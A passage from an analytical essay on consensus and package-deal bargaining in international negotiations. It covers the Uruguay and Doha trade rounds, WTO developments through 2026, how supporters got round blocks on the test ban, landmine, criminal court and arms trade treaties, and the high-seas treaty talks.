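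The round was supposed to end in Brussels in December 1990, but disagreement over farming stopped it again. According to Davis, the Latin American delegations walked out and said they would negotiate nothing unless the United States, the Community and Japan agreed on substantial farm reform. The Latin American countries had much smaller markets, but the single package let them hold up the services and patent rules that the large economies wanted.

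Arthur Dunkel, the GATT's director-general, gave governments a draft of the whole agreement in December 1991. Negotiators had already settled much of the text, and Dunkel and the chairs of the negotiating groups filled the gaps with their own terms. The draft was a chair's text for an entire trade round, although governments still had to negotiate their individual tariff cuts and services commitments. Any government could ask for changes, but reopening one part could lead others to reopen the parts they disliked.

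The draft also showed companies what they stood to gain. Davis reports that Japan's export association endorsed it immediately and urged the government to be more flexible on farming.

European governments rejected the draft's farm terms, but in 1992 they reformed their own farm policy by lowering guaranteed prices and paying farmers directly. That year the United States also threatened prohibitive duties on European wine in a dispute over oilseed subsidies. In November the two sides reached a compromise at Blair House in Washington. It reduced the required cut in the volume of subsidised exports from 24% in Dunkel's draft to 21%. It also exempted the Community's new direct payments from cuts.

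France still objected, and negotiators softened the terms once more before the round closed on 15 December 1993. That was the last day President Bill Clinton could notify Congress of a deal under its fast-track procedure. Japan agreed to end its ban on imported rice, which its farmers had defended with mass protests. Ministers signed the package in Marrakesh in April 1994.

### The closing move

A government that disliked the package might have preferred to stay in the 1947 agreement and keep its existing market access. The United States and the European Community removed that option by joining the WTO, whose rules included a new and legally separate version of the GATT, and withdrawing from the 1947 agreement. Their withdrawal ended their duty to give most-favoured-nation treatment to countries that stayed in the old agreement.

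Suppose a developing country values its existing market access at 10, the new package at 8, and trading without guaranteed access at 3. While the old agreement lasts, the country should refuse the package. Once its two largest customers leave that agreement, refusing would get it only 3 instead of 10, so it should accept, even though it will be 2 worse off than before the round. Members then adopt the package by consensus, although it does not make every member better off than under the old rules.

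The legal scholar Richard Steinberg, whom Wolfe cites as a participant in the round, built a general argument on this episode in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002). He distinguishes law-based bargaining, in which each state's formal right to object counts, from power-based bargaining, in which strong states use pressure from outside the rules. Law-based bargaining produces fairly balanced results that leave everyone better off. Power-based bargaining also ends in formal consensus, but its results may be unbalanced and may not benefit every state. Steinberg argues that governments have launched trade rounds through law-based bargaining and closed them through power-based bargaining. He argues that strong states tolerate the consensus rule partly because they learn from the long talks what other states will accept.

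Stronger states do not always get what they want, however. Wolfe points out that the United States began the round demanding an end to farm subsidies and finished far from that goal. He also thinks that governments often do not know exactly what they want and change their minds when given good reasons. Jones (2014), in *When do weak states win?*, found that small African, Caribbean and Pacific countries influenced even very unequal trade talks with Europe. In the Latin American walkout in Brussels, weaker states also used the rules to good effect.

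These objections are more about what a deal contains than how it is concluded. A small country can win better terms during the talks and still have no practical way to refuse the result. Steinberg's argument is therefore most convincing for 1994, when two governments controlled the largest markets and could agree with each other. It applies less to rounds without those conditions, such as the Doha Round.

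### Davis's evidence on farm trade

Davis tested whether linking farming to other sectors in trade negotiations makes governments open their farm markets. She expected linkage to work through domestic politics, because farmers lobby hard against imports and a package gives manufacturers a reason to lobby for opening those markets.

She analysed American demands from 1970 to 1999 for lower farm barriers, 153 to Japan and 114 to Europe. A case usually covered one product in one negotiation, such as beef in the Uruguay Round. She coded each outcome as no, minor or major liberalisation, and rated how closely the talks linked farming to other sectors, from 0 for talks about farming alone to 3 for an all-or-nothing package. The Uruguay Round scored 3 and the Tokyo Round 2. Her statistical model also accounted for American threats, budget pressure, economic growth and domestic politics.

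| Change, with other factors held constant | Effect on the chance of major liberalisation in Japan | Effect in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| From no linkage to the strongest linkage | Up 70 percentage points | Up 41 points |
| A GATT ruling against the policy | Up 66 points | No significant effect |
| From no American threat to the strongest | Up 38 points | No significant effect |

Linkage was the only one of the three that worked in both places. A later version, Davis's *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (2004), combined the statistics with case studies and reached the same conclusion about linkage. She contrasts this with a 1998 Pacific trade meeting where countries could choose whether to join each part of the deal. Japan refused even small concessions on fish, and its business groups kept largely quiet.

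The direction of the effect is easier to trust than its exact size. About 47 of her cases come from the Uruguay Round, which supplies much of the evidence on the strongest kind of linkage. The products in these cases shared the same negotiators, deadline and political moment, so they are not independent tests. She also counted turning a quota into a tariff as major liberalisation. The round required this for nearly all farm products, and some of the new tariffs were so high that they kept out almost as many imports as the quotas had. Her study tested whether packages open farm markets, not whether governments manage to conclude them.

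### The Doha Round and its collapse in 2008

The Doha Round began in Qatar in November 2001, and its mandate again made nearly everything part of a single undertaking. In 2003 the United States and the European Union presented a joint farm proposal before a ministerial conference in Cancún. A new coalition led by Brazil and India and including China rejected the proposal, and the conference failed. In the Uruguay Round, a 1992 compromise on farming between the Americans and Europeans had been enough to get the talks moving again.

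The Doha Round's best chance came in July 2008, when ministers from a few dozen members bargained in Geneva for nine days. A month earlier, Wolfe wrote that many negotiators thought they had recently had their best few months of real bargaining since the Uruguay Round ended. Pascal Lamy, the WTO's director-general, had a list of 20 topics to settle. Positions converged on 18, and the talks broke down on the nineteenth.

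That topic was a safeguard that would let developing countries raise farm tariffs when imports surged. The dispute was about when they could go above the tariff ceilings they had accepted before the round. Lamy proposed that imports would first have to rise 40% above their recent average, so a country that normally imported 100,000 tonnes of rice could not exceed its ceiling until imports passed 140,000 tonnes. India, supported by China, wanted a much lower threshold to protect poor farmers. The United States thought a low threshold could take away market access its exporters already had.

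The failure probably had causes beyond this one percentage. Farm exporters and importers disagreed about the purpose of the whole round, and ministers had not yet reached the last topic, cotton, which was also contentious. But under the single undertaking, disagreement over the percentage was enough to hold up all 18 topics on which ministers had converged.

More fundamentally, refusing a deal carried less risk than in 1994. India and Brazil already had guaranteed access to foreign markets under WTO rules, which they would keep if the round failed. To threaten that access, the United States and the European Union would have had to leave the WTO, giving up the patent and services rules they had won there and their own guaranteed access to China, which joined in December 2001. In terms of the earlier example, the no-agreement alternative stayed close to 10.

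Exporters in rich countries also had less reason to fight for the deal. Industrial tariffs there were already low, and their governments could seek better access through agreements with individual countries. This probably weakened the domestic pressure that Davis describes.

By December 2009, ministers from rich and poor countries were complaining that they could not benefit from the least controversial parts of the Doha Round until the whole package was agreed. *Some Thoughts on "Single Undertakings"* (2009) quotes a news report describing calls to break the round into smaller deals. *A framework for WTO reform* (Pauwelyn, 2026) calls the single package a straitjacket. Wolfe defended it because a government that gives way on farming usually wants something in another sector in return. In *The WTO Single Undertaking as Negotiating Technique and Constitutive Metaphor* (2009), he argued more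 modestly that the rule shapes what outcome is possible but does not cause one.

### Early agreements on separate subjects

In 2011 ministers accepted that they would not finish the Doha Round soon and decided to pursue agreements on parts of it. The round's mandate, like the 1986 mandate for the Uruguay Round, allowed early agreements.

The first large agreement separated from the Doha package was the Trade Facilitation Agreement of 2013, which simplifies customs procedures. The subject was easy to separate because a country usually gains from clearing goods faster at its own border. Developing countries could also choose when to apply many of the rules, and could make some of them conditional on receiving aid. But adoption still required consensus, so a member could link the agreement to another subject even after it had left the package. India blocked formal adoption in July 2014 until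 it received assurances about its public food stocks. The agreement took effect in 2017.

Talks on fisheries subsidies began in 2001 and produced an agreement in 2022. It bans subsidies for illegal fishing and for fishing overexploited stocks, but members postponed the larger question of subsidies that help fleets grow too big. The agreement entered into force in September 2025. It will end four years later unless members adopt rules on those fleet-building subsidies or decide to keep the agreement without them.

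Farming shows the limits of this approach. In 2015 ministers agreed to abolish farm export subsidies, but they have made little progress on the larger domestic subsidies. Once governments have settled the easy subjects, those that want farm reform have less to offer in exchange.

### The 2026 ministerial conference

WTO members that want new rules now often negotiate them without the others. The results, called plurilateral agreements, bind only the governments that join. But a group needs the consent of all 166 WTO members to add its agreement to the organisation's rulebook, which would let the group use the WTO's dispute system.

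Ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. Junio (2026), in *MC14 in Yaoundé*, reports that 129 members backed an agreement to make foreign investment easier, and that 165 of the 166 reportedly favoured adding it to the rulebook, but they could not add it without consensus. Some opposition to such agreements is hard to explain by what a government stands to gain or lose from the particular deal. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) notes that the group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states has nothing positive to say about plurilateral agreements, though two-thirds of its members have joined the one on investment.

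Ministers also let a ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software and films, expire for the first time since 1998. According to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026), the United States and Brazil were both willing to extend the ban, but the United States wanted a long or permanent extension and Brazil would accept only about two years. In response, 66 members with about 70% of world trade decided to go ahead with their own agreement on electronic commerce, in which they promise not to charge each other such duties. It needs 45 ratifications to enter into force.

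Ministers did adopt some smaller decisions, on small economies and on special treatment for developing countries, and they agreed to continue the fisheries talks. They sent draft texts on WTO reform and other subjects back to Geneva, according to the WTO's release *MC14 concludes with adopted decisions, progress on key outstanding issues* (2026). The conference chair said they had run out of time. Six months later, in a paper quoted in Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026), his government complained that most ministers had left each of the last four conferences after about two days, before the decisions were due.

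The consensus rule has also weakened part of the Uruguay bargain. The United States used it to block new appeal judges, and the WTO's appeals body stopped working in 2019, so a government that loses a dispute can once again avoid a final ruling by appealing. Junio counts 61 members in a substitute arrangement for appeals.

The WTO's General Council met in October 2026 but still neither renewed the ban on electronic duties nor agreed on reform, according to McLoone's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (2026). At the same meeting, the United States criticised the director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, for accepting the deposit of the electronic commerce agreement, and the European Union defended her, as Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports.

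Britain's ambassador told members in November that progress was most likely on fisheries. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Statement for Trade Negotiations Committee* (2026), he said that the share of overfished stocks had grown from 18% to nearly 40% since the talks began, and warned that the existing agreement could be lost. In *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete* (2026), Trade β Blog expects full negotiations to restart in 2027. The next ministerial conference, due in 2028 according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026), will probably be the last before the fisheries agreement could lapse in September 2029.

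## When a few states block consensus: the test ban, landmines, the criminal court and the arms trade

Supporters of four treaties went ahead without every government's agreement. When conferences deadlocked over the nuclear test ban in 1996 and the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, supporters took the texts to the UN General Assembly, which could adopt them by vote. Governments that already wanted a landmine ban negotiated one outside the UN in 1997. The Rome conference created the International Criminal Court in 1998 by a vote that the United States lost. All of these treaties except the test ban are in force.

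### From 1,200 brackets to one text

Talks on a complete nuclear test ban began in January 1994 in the Conference on Disarmament, the consensus body that had recently finished the chemical weapons treaty. By September delegates had a 95-page rolling text with over a thousand pairs of brackets, according to the Acronym Institute. The text had 1,200 brackets when they returned to it in January 1996, and the General Assembly wanted a treaty that year.

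Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks in 1996, replaced this text in stages. The fullest account is Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009). She had campaigned for a test ban before reporting on the talks from Geneva, and she clearly wanted the treaty to succeed. In February Iran and then Australia presented complete drafts, which were surprisingly similar. On 28 March Ramaker issued an outline that kept many brackets but suggested clean wording where it had wide support. He put four Chinese proposals in brackets at the very end, including one to allow nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. This showed everyone else that he did not expect the proposals to survive, without letting China complain that he had deleted them.

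Ramaker's draft of 28 May had no brackets. Pakistan's ambassador had warned him against a treaty "which descends from heaven", and China, India and Russia had protested too. Ramaker assured them that he was not telling anyone to take it or leave it, but the full committee hardly negotiated after that. He consulted governments one at a time and met with a group of 16 states on the hardest issues. Most of the draft was unsurprising, so delegates accepted it as the new basis for the talks. They did not expect to be stuck with its wording so quickly, and this mattered most for the article on entry into force.

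### Why the treaty names 44 states

Britain, Russia and China wanted the treaty to take effect only when eight states had ratified it: the five recognised nuclear powers, plus India, Israel and Pakistan. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that if any 65 ratifications were enough, as in the chemical weapons treaty, the test ban might take effect without any of the countries that mattered. Most other governments preferred either a simple number of ratifications or a list that members could waive after a few years. Japan and South Africa also feared that naming only the eight would make India, Israel and Pakistan look like legitimate nuclear powers. So negotiators looked for a longer list that happened to include all eight.

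In his May draft Ramaker listed the 37 states that were to host certain monitoring stations or laboratories. Nobody had formally proposed this, and he later said he had chosen it for that reason, as a placeholder that no delegation would feel it had to defend. Russia promptly declared the article final, and China and Pakistan endorsed it. India had said in January that it wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming within ten years. It now objected that the list was coercive, and on 26 June it withdrew its stations from the planned network.

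That evening delegates met to discuss the problem. Weston reportedly said that India was "wriggling on the end of a hook", and the Indian ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, answered that India was no longer a colony. British officials at a summit in Lyon soon telephoned Weston to tell him to be more flexible, but it was too late to change anything. On 28 June Ramaker issued a new list of the 44 states that were taking part in the newly enlarged Conference as members and that, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, had nuclear power or research reactors.

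The United States had preferred a looser rule but decided to defend the existing text. One of its delegates told the Conference on Disarmament that more negotiation would probably doom the treaty. The United States then reopened the text to satisfy China, which wanted any on-site inspection to need approval from at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had chosen the opposite rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. Indian newspapers noted that China could get a change after the deadline while India could not.

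On 8 August India proposed that any 65 ratifications should be enough for the treaty to take effect, which would have removed India's own power to delay it. The other governments did not take up the proposal, though it was one of the few that would have brought the treaty into force by now.

| Rule | Who proposed it | Would it have been met by 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Any 65 states | India, August 1996 | Yes |
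| 40 states, including the five recognised nuclear powers | Sweden, 1993 | No, because the United States and China have not ratified |
| 95% of the states on a list | The United States | No, if applied to the final list, since 35 of 44 is about 80% |
| 65 of 68 states with nuclear technology | Iran, February 1996 | No, because more than three are missing |
| Every state on a list or, after five years, any 75 states | Ramaker, June 1996 | Probably, by about 2002 |
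| All 44 named states | Adopted | No |

A rule that requires every state on a long list to ratify is fragile even when nearly all of them are willing. If each of 44 states were 95% likely to ratify, and each decided independently, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be only about 10%. In reality the decisions depend on each other, since Pakistan has said in effect that it is waiting for India.

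### How the text reached the General Assembly

In August India refused to join a consensus on the treaty. It let the committee send the full Conference a procedural report without the treaty attached. Then India and Iran stopped the Conference from forwarding even that report to New York. The Conference had never before failed to adopt a treaty it had negotiated.

During a speech of thanks just before the session closed on 22 August, the Belgian ambassador suddenly asked the Conference to issue the draft treaty as an official document. The president recorded the decision before anyone objected. A few hours later Australia asked for a meeting of the General Assembly and attached the Belgian document to a resolution adopting the treaty. The resolution had 127 sponsors, more than two-thirds of the UN's members, so nobody had much hope of amending the text. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September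 by 158 votes to 3 (India, Bhutan and Libya), with 5 abstentions.

The manoeuvre took 19 days and removed India's veto over adoption. But the supporters had to keep the text unchanged, since any amendment would have invited others, and the text listed India among the 44 states that had to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. India could therefore still block the treaty by not ratifying it, as could each of the other 43. Ghose told the Assembly that India would never sign and that the treaty would "never enter into force" with that article in it.

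### The test ban in 2026

Thirty years later, nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel, which have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have done neither. Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023. Worldwide, 188 states have signed and 179 have ratified, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What is the CTBT?"). Tonga became the latest on 7 July 2026, according to Overheid.nl's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. Mehr News Agency's *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites* reports that Iran's delegate said attacks on the country's nuclear sites could further delay entry into force.

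The treaty has had effects even though it is not in force. Its preparatory organisation in Vienna has built more than 90% of a network of 337 monitoring facilities, which detected North Korea's first test in 2006 within hours. But the organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. Fewer than 12 nuclear tests have taken place in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. This is partly because Russia and the United States had declared moratoriums before the talks began. Moratoriums are easier to abandon than a treaty, and in late 2025 both countries threatened to resume testing.

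Johnson blames the entry-into-force article for the treaty's long delay and thinks China, Russia and Britain would all have accepted a looser one. Her evidence about Russia is a former American official's memory of a memo from Moscow, which suggested that the five nuclear powers conclude the treaty among themselves and then open it to others. If that is right, Russia did not need India's ratification, but the evidence rests on one person's memory. A looser rule would have given members access to inspections and put more pressure on the states outside. It would not by itself have persuaded the US Senate, which voted against ratification in 1999, so the treaty might now be in force without the countries most able to test.

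### Landmines: a ban among willing states

Antipersonnel mines explode when someone steps on or near them, and they keep killing civilians long after a war ends. In May 1996 governments finished revising the rules on mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Because that forum works by consensus and several military powers would not give up mines, the new rules limited their use without banning them. The forum now discusses autonomous weapons, and supporters of rules on those weapons may leave it because a few states can block agreement there.

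Canada invited governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa that October. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting their governments back to sign a treaty by December 1997. A core group that included Austria, Belgium, Canada, Norway and South Africa organised the talks and worked closely with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of private groups. Austria wrote the draft, which started from a complete ban, and revised it after each round of comments.

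The core group chose its aim before bringing governments together to negotiate, whereas governments in a consensus forum meet first and then look for an aim they can share. Only governments that endorsed a declaration in favour of a total ban could take full part in the final conference in Oslo, and others could only observe. The conference could also adopt the treaty by a two-thirds vote, so a government that joined to weaken the text would have needed many allies.

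The United States decided to take part only weeks before the Oslo conference. It wanted an exception for the Korean peninsula, a delay before some of the rules applied, a right to withdraw during a war, and permission to keep the small mines that protect its anti-tank mines. It found too little support and gave up on 17 September 1997. The conference adopted the treaty the next day, without a vote, and 122 states signed it that December. The treaty allows no reservations. It received the 40 ratifications it needed within a year.

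The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined the mine ban treaty, but it has still had a large effect. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, legal exports have almost stopped, and recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. The end of several wars also helped reduce casualties, and the early records are incomplete, so nobody can say exactly how many lives the ban saved.

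That progress has partly reversed. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. Myanmar and Syria, neither of them members, had the most casualties. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the treaty, its first withdrawals, citing the "security situation in our region", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Ukraine is still a member, but it is using and making mines and has tried to suspend the treaty during its war with Russia, although the treaty does not allow suspension. Lebanon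 joined recently, and 162 states remain bound.

All five departing states border Russia or are close to it. The core group could write a stronger treaty in 1997 because it did not need Russia's agreement, and for about 25 years Russia's absence did these neighbours little harm. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they were no longer willing to give up a weapon that Russia had kept.

### Rome: a package on the last day

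The conference on an International Criminal Court opened in Rome on 15 June 1998 and was scheduled to last five weeks. Governments had spent years preparing a draft, but it still contained some 1,400 brackets marking text not yet agreed. Philippe Kirsch, a Canadian diplomat, chaired the main negotiating committee with help from a small group of officers called the Bureau. Two weeks before the end, IPS quoted a Western diplomat who thought it increasingly unlikely that delegates would settle every dispute in time, partly because they were wary of creating a court without American support. Bosnia's ambassador warned that a second conference might never regain the momentum.

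The hardest question was whom the court could try. South Korea proposed that it could act if any one of four states had accepted its authority: the state where the crime took place, the state of the accused, the state holding the accused, or the state of the victim. The United States wanted to require the consent of the accused person's own state, which would have protected American soldiers abroad for as long as the United States did not join the court. Delegates also disagreed about whether a prosecutor could open cases without a request from a government or the UN Security Council. David Scheffer, the head of the American delegation, complained that the Bureau's draft ignored the speakers who opposed giving the prosecutor this power, more than a quarter of the total by his count.

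The Bureau handed out a complete package in the early hours of 17 July, the last day.

| Dispute | What the package did |
|---|---|
| Whose consent the court needs | Kept two of South Korea's four states, the place of the crime and the nationality of the accused |
| Independent prosecutor | Allowed one, but judges must approve an investigation that the prosecutor starts alone |
| Security Council | Let it suspend a case for a year at a time |
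| War crimes | Let a new member exempt its own nationals for seven years, as France wanted |
| Aggression | Listed it as a crime but left the definition for later |

*The Birth of the International Criminal Court* (2016) credits the Bureau with a leading role in putting this package together and with going to "considerable lengths" to consult delegations. Members of the Bureau wrote their own account, *The Rome Conference on an International Criminal Court* (1999), so some of the best evidence about how fairly they worked comes from them. Other delegates had less than a day to read the whole statute and no time to trade one clause for another.

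That evening India proposed adding nuclear weapons to the list of banned weapons and removing the Security Council's role. The United States proposed its rule on consent. Norway responded to each amendment with a motion to take no action, which asks delegates to vote on whether to consider an amendment, without judging its merits. A government that agreed with India about nuclear weapons could therefore help block the amendment without voting against it. The motion against India's amendment passed by 114 votes to 16, with 20 abstentions, and the one against the American amendment by 113 to 17, with 25 abstentions. At the Law of the Sea Conference in 1982, Tommy Koh had persuaded most sponsors to withdraw their amendments. Norway's motions were a faster way to dispose of amendments, and Kirsch had only a few hours.

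The United States then asked for a vote on the statute itself. The conference adopted it by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. It kept no record of how each country voted, but the United States, China and Israel said they had voted against it. The court began work in 2002, after 60 states had ratified the statute. More than 120 states have joined, but the United States, Russia, China and India have not.

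Staying out does not fully protect these countries, because the court can try anyone for a crime committed on a member's territory. This was the rule the United States had tried hardest to remove, and it has since imposed sanctions on court officials. The majority at Rome won the rule they wanted, but as a result the court faces opposition from the most powerful states, whose help it often needs to make arrests.

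### The Arms Trade Treaty

In 2012 governments tried to agree on common rules for the trade in conventional weapons, then worth about $70 billion a year. The United States, the largest exporter, insisted on consensus. That July it said it needed more time, Russia and China quickly agreed, and the conference ended without a treaty. The General Assembly called a final conference for March 2013. As Global News explains, governments could now return to the Assembly for a vote if consensus failed. The treaty's supporters therefore had a way around a block before the talks began, whereas Australia had to improvise one after India blocked the test ban in 1996.

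On 28 March 2013 the United States supported the draft Arms Trade Treaty, but Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it. They complained that it was flawed and did not ban sales to rebel groups, according to The Moscow Times' *Iran, North Korea, Syria Block UN Arms Trade Treaty*. The draft did lack such a ban, and Syria's government was fighting rebels whom other states were arming. But the three also had less respectable reasons to object. Iran and North Korea, for example, were under UN arms embargoes that the treaty would reinforce. Mexico suggested adopting the text anyway, since the UN had no agreed definition of consensus. Russia protested, and the conference's president did not attempt to adopt it. At the Cancún climate talks three years earlier, the chair had overruled Bolivia, the only country to object.

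The Arms Control Association's *Arms Trade Treaty Moves to UN Assembly* reports that a group of more than 90 countries, including the United States, sent the text to the Assembly. The text needed two-thirds of the votes and passed on 2 April by 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions, according to DW's *UN Arms Trade Treaty* (2013). The same three countries voted against it. MercoPress' *UN approves first-ever historic arms trade treaty* (2013) lists China, Russia and India among the abstainers.

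The Assembly adopted the text that negotiators had written to win consensus. It forbids a government to sell arms that it knows will be used for genocide or certain other crimes. For other sales, the exporting government has to weigh the risks, and must refuse only if it judges the danger of serious abuse to be "overriding". Many supporters had wanted a lower threshold. The treaty took effect in December 2014, and more than 110 states have joined, including China in 2020. The United States had insisted on consensus and had helped to shape the text through it. It signed the treaty in 2013 but never ratified it, and President Donald Trump renounced the signature in 2019.

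### What each route gained and lost

| Treaty | Time taken to get round the block | Effect on the content | Participation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | 19 days | None; the text stayed as negotiated | Not in force |
| Landmines | 16 months from the weak rules of May 1996 | A complete ban in place of limits | 162 states, without the United States, Russia, China or India |
| Criminal court | Part of one day | The package survived intact | More than 120 states, without the same four |
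| Arms trade | 5 days | None; the text stayed as negotiated | More than 110 states, including China but not the other three |

Transferring a treaty to the Assembly is quick because the negotiating is already over, but the text can no longer be improved and keeps every concession its supporters made to governments that may never join. The landmine group left the consensus talks earlier and had to organise an entire negotiation, but it got the treaty it wanted. Leaving early does not seem to have reduced participation much, since the landmine treaty has more members than the court or the Arms Trade Treaty. The comparison slightly favours the landmine treaty, because many of its members had few mines to give up.

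### The case for a veto

Weston defended the strict test ban rule on the grounds that some states matter more than others. A test ban achieves little without the countries able to test, and if those countries can block the treaty, the others have to find terms acceptable to them. China used this power well in 1996. It dropped its demand that peaceful nuclear explosions be allowed, secured an inspection rule it could accept, and signed. It has announced no test since. Having a veto can also persuade a reluctant power to join negotiations, as it did with the United States in the arms trade talks.

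The consensus rule, however, gives every state the same veto. North Korea could block the Arms Trade Treaty as easily as the United States could, though the treaty could work well without North Korea. The rule also rewards governments for holding out, since the others keep offering concessions until the last day and cannot take them back if the holdout then refuses to join. India might fairly have replied that it was not holding out in this way. It had said for months what it would not accept, and the other governments insisted on naming it in the test ban treaty.

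Johnson argues that treaties should start without the reluctant states and draw them in later. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed only 43 ratifications and took effect in 1970, and China and France, which had at first refused to join, joined in 1992. France never joined the 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere, but it stopped such tests after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice in 1973. When the chemical weapons treaty was about to take effect, President Bill Clinton's officials could warn the Senate that the United States would lose posts and influence if it was not a member by then. These examples support Johnson's argument, but India, Israel and Pakistan have stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than fifty years, and all three have nuclear weapons.

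Going ahead without a state is most dangerous when it could exploit the restraint of the others. A country that gives up mines or nuclear tests may fall behind a rival that keeps them, whereas joining the criminal court does not make a country easier to invade if its neighbour stays out. Ramaker tried to address this concern, which Egypt and Pakistan had raised, in his paper of June 1996. It would have allowed 75 states to bring the test ban into force after five years without the holdouts, but any state that had ratified could have put off its own obligations until all the listed states had joined. Four governments, including Pakistan, rejected the paper.

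## Recent UN negotiations on the high seas, pandemics and plastic pollution

Three recent UN negotiations have had very different results. A treaty to protect marine life on the high seas took effect in January 2026. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but it will not open for signature until they finish an annex. Talks on plastic pollution were supposed to take two years, but they have lasted four and have not produced an agreed draft. In all three, negotiators put off at least part of the question that divided them most.

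### Four subjects and a voting rule

When governments negotiated the Law of the Sea Convention in the 1970s, people believed that hardly anything lived below the sunlit part of the ocean. The lawyer Cymie Payne makes this point in *Reaching Beyond the Limits of National Jurisdiction* (Milano, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a panel discussion among participants in the talks on the new high seas treaty. Because of this belief, the Convention has few specific rules for protecting life in the nearly two-thirds of the ocean outside national waters.

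In 2011 a UN working group agreed by consensus to treat four subjects as one package: marine genetic resources (the useful genetic material of sea creatures) and who should share in their benefits, protected areas, environmental impact assessments, and training and technology for poorer countries. The European Union cared most about conservation, and developing countries cared most about genetic resources and technology, so neither could expect an agreement on its own priorities alone. Some countries, including the United States, doubted for years that a new treaty was necessary.

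A preparatory committee met in 2016 and 2017 to recommend what the high seas treaty should contain. It sent the General Assembly a list of elements that most delegations supported and a list of disputes, and marked both as not reflecting consensus. The Assembly still called a conference, and told delegates to make every effort in good faith to agree by consensus, but its resolution allowed two-thirds of those present and voting to decide if they failed. Every delegation therefore knew before the first session that a small group could not block the treaty forever. Roach (2021), in *BBNJ Treaty Negotiations 2019*, notes that these rules closely follow the gentleman's agreement of the earlier Law of the Sea Conference.

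### Rena Lee's drafts and small groups

The conference elected Rena Lee, a Singaporean diplomat, as its president. Over five sessions, the last held in two parts, she moved from a paper without treaty language to a single draft.

| Session | What Lee gave the delegates |
|---|---|
| September 2018 | A short paper listing subjects to discuss |
| March 2019 | An "aid to negotiations" with several options on each subject |
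| August 2019 | A first draft in treaty language |
| March 2022, after a delay caused by COVID-19 | A revised draft, to which delegations proposed changes |
| August 2022 | A draft with most of the options removed, which she updated during the session |
| February 2023 | A further update, and another over the middle weekend |

At one point she invited proposals and received about 800 pages. She removed most of the options from the text before the August 2022 session because delegates who are offered three versions tend to pick one and defend it. With one version, they had to explain what was wrong with it, which is also the idea behind Fisher's one-text method. She kept options in a few provisions to signal that these would probably form the core of the final bargain.

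Lee also used wording to provoke discussion. Delegates broadly agreed that the rules on genetic resources should not cover fish caught for food, but they had not worked out exactly what to exclude. In her first draft, she deliberately excluded both "fish and fish as a commodity" to make delegates think about how much they wanted to leave out.

Delegates still had to accept these drafts. On the last morning of the August 2022 session, she issued a text that some states refused to use as the basis for further talks because it did not include all views. They preferred a version from five days earlier, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–26 August 2022* (2022) records. For the next session, she prepared a new draft that included most of what small groups had worked out in August.

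Lee had introduced the small groups that August. Each brought together the five or six delegations that cared most about one paragraph, and they had to settle it and report back. Anyone else could join, because she did not want to spend negotiating time arguing over who belonged. So many groups met at once that delegates complained. Before the next session, she limited the number of groups and announced where and when each would meet and who would run it. She thinks the earlier chaos also created a sense of urgency, but that may be too generous, since the August session failed.

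People often asked Lee to run the conference as Tommy Koh and his predecessor had run theirs. She replied that she would if delegates gave up their phones and laptops and met for ten weeks at a time. Her sessions lasted two weeks, and many delegations changed members between sessions, so newcomers reopened old arguments. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 20 February* (2023) describes this as a real disadvantage.

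### The last 36 hours

The hardest subject was genetic resources. Suppose a research ship collects a microbe near a deep-sea vent and a company later uses one of its enzymes in a profitable medicine. Developing countries argued that such a microbe was part of the common heritage of humankind, so everyone should share the profits. Developed countries argued that anyone may do research on the high seas and that the shared benefits could take the form of samples and data. Governments had made much the same arguments about seabed minerals fifty years earlier.

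On Friday 3 March 2023, Lee took the delegations into closed consultations that lasted about 36 hours. Any state could attend, but observers could not. Early on Saturday the delegates agreed on genetic resources and money, which allowed them to settle the provisions that depended on those two issues.

| Subject | What delegates disagreed about | What the treaty does |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic resources | Whether to share money as well as samples and data | Requires both, but leaves most of the terms for payment to later meetings |
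| Protected areas | Whether a majority could create one | Allows a three-quarters vote if consensus fails |
| Impact assessments | Whether the parties together should decide if a project goes ahead | Leaves the decision to the state responsible, though others can register concerns |
| Training and technology | How firmly to oblige rich countries to help | Requires help with training, and cooperation on technology |

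Developing countries therefore got the principle of shared profits, and states that wanted conservation got a way to create protected areas over a minority's objection. States whose ships and companies work on the high seas kept control over their own projects and avoided the article on patents that some developing countries had wanted.

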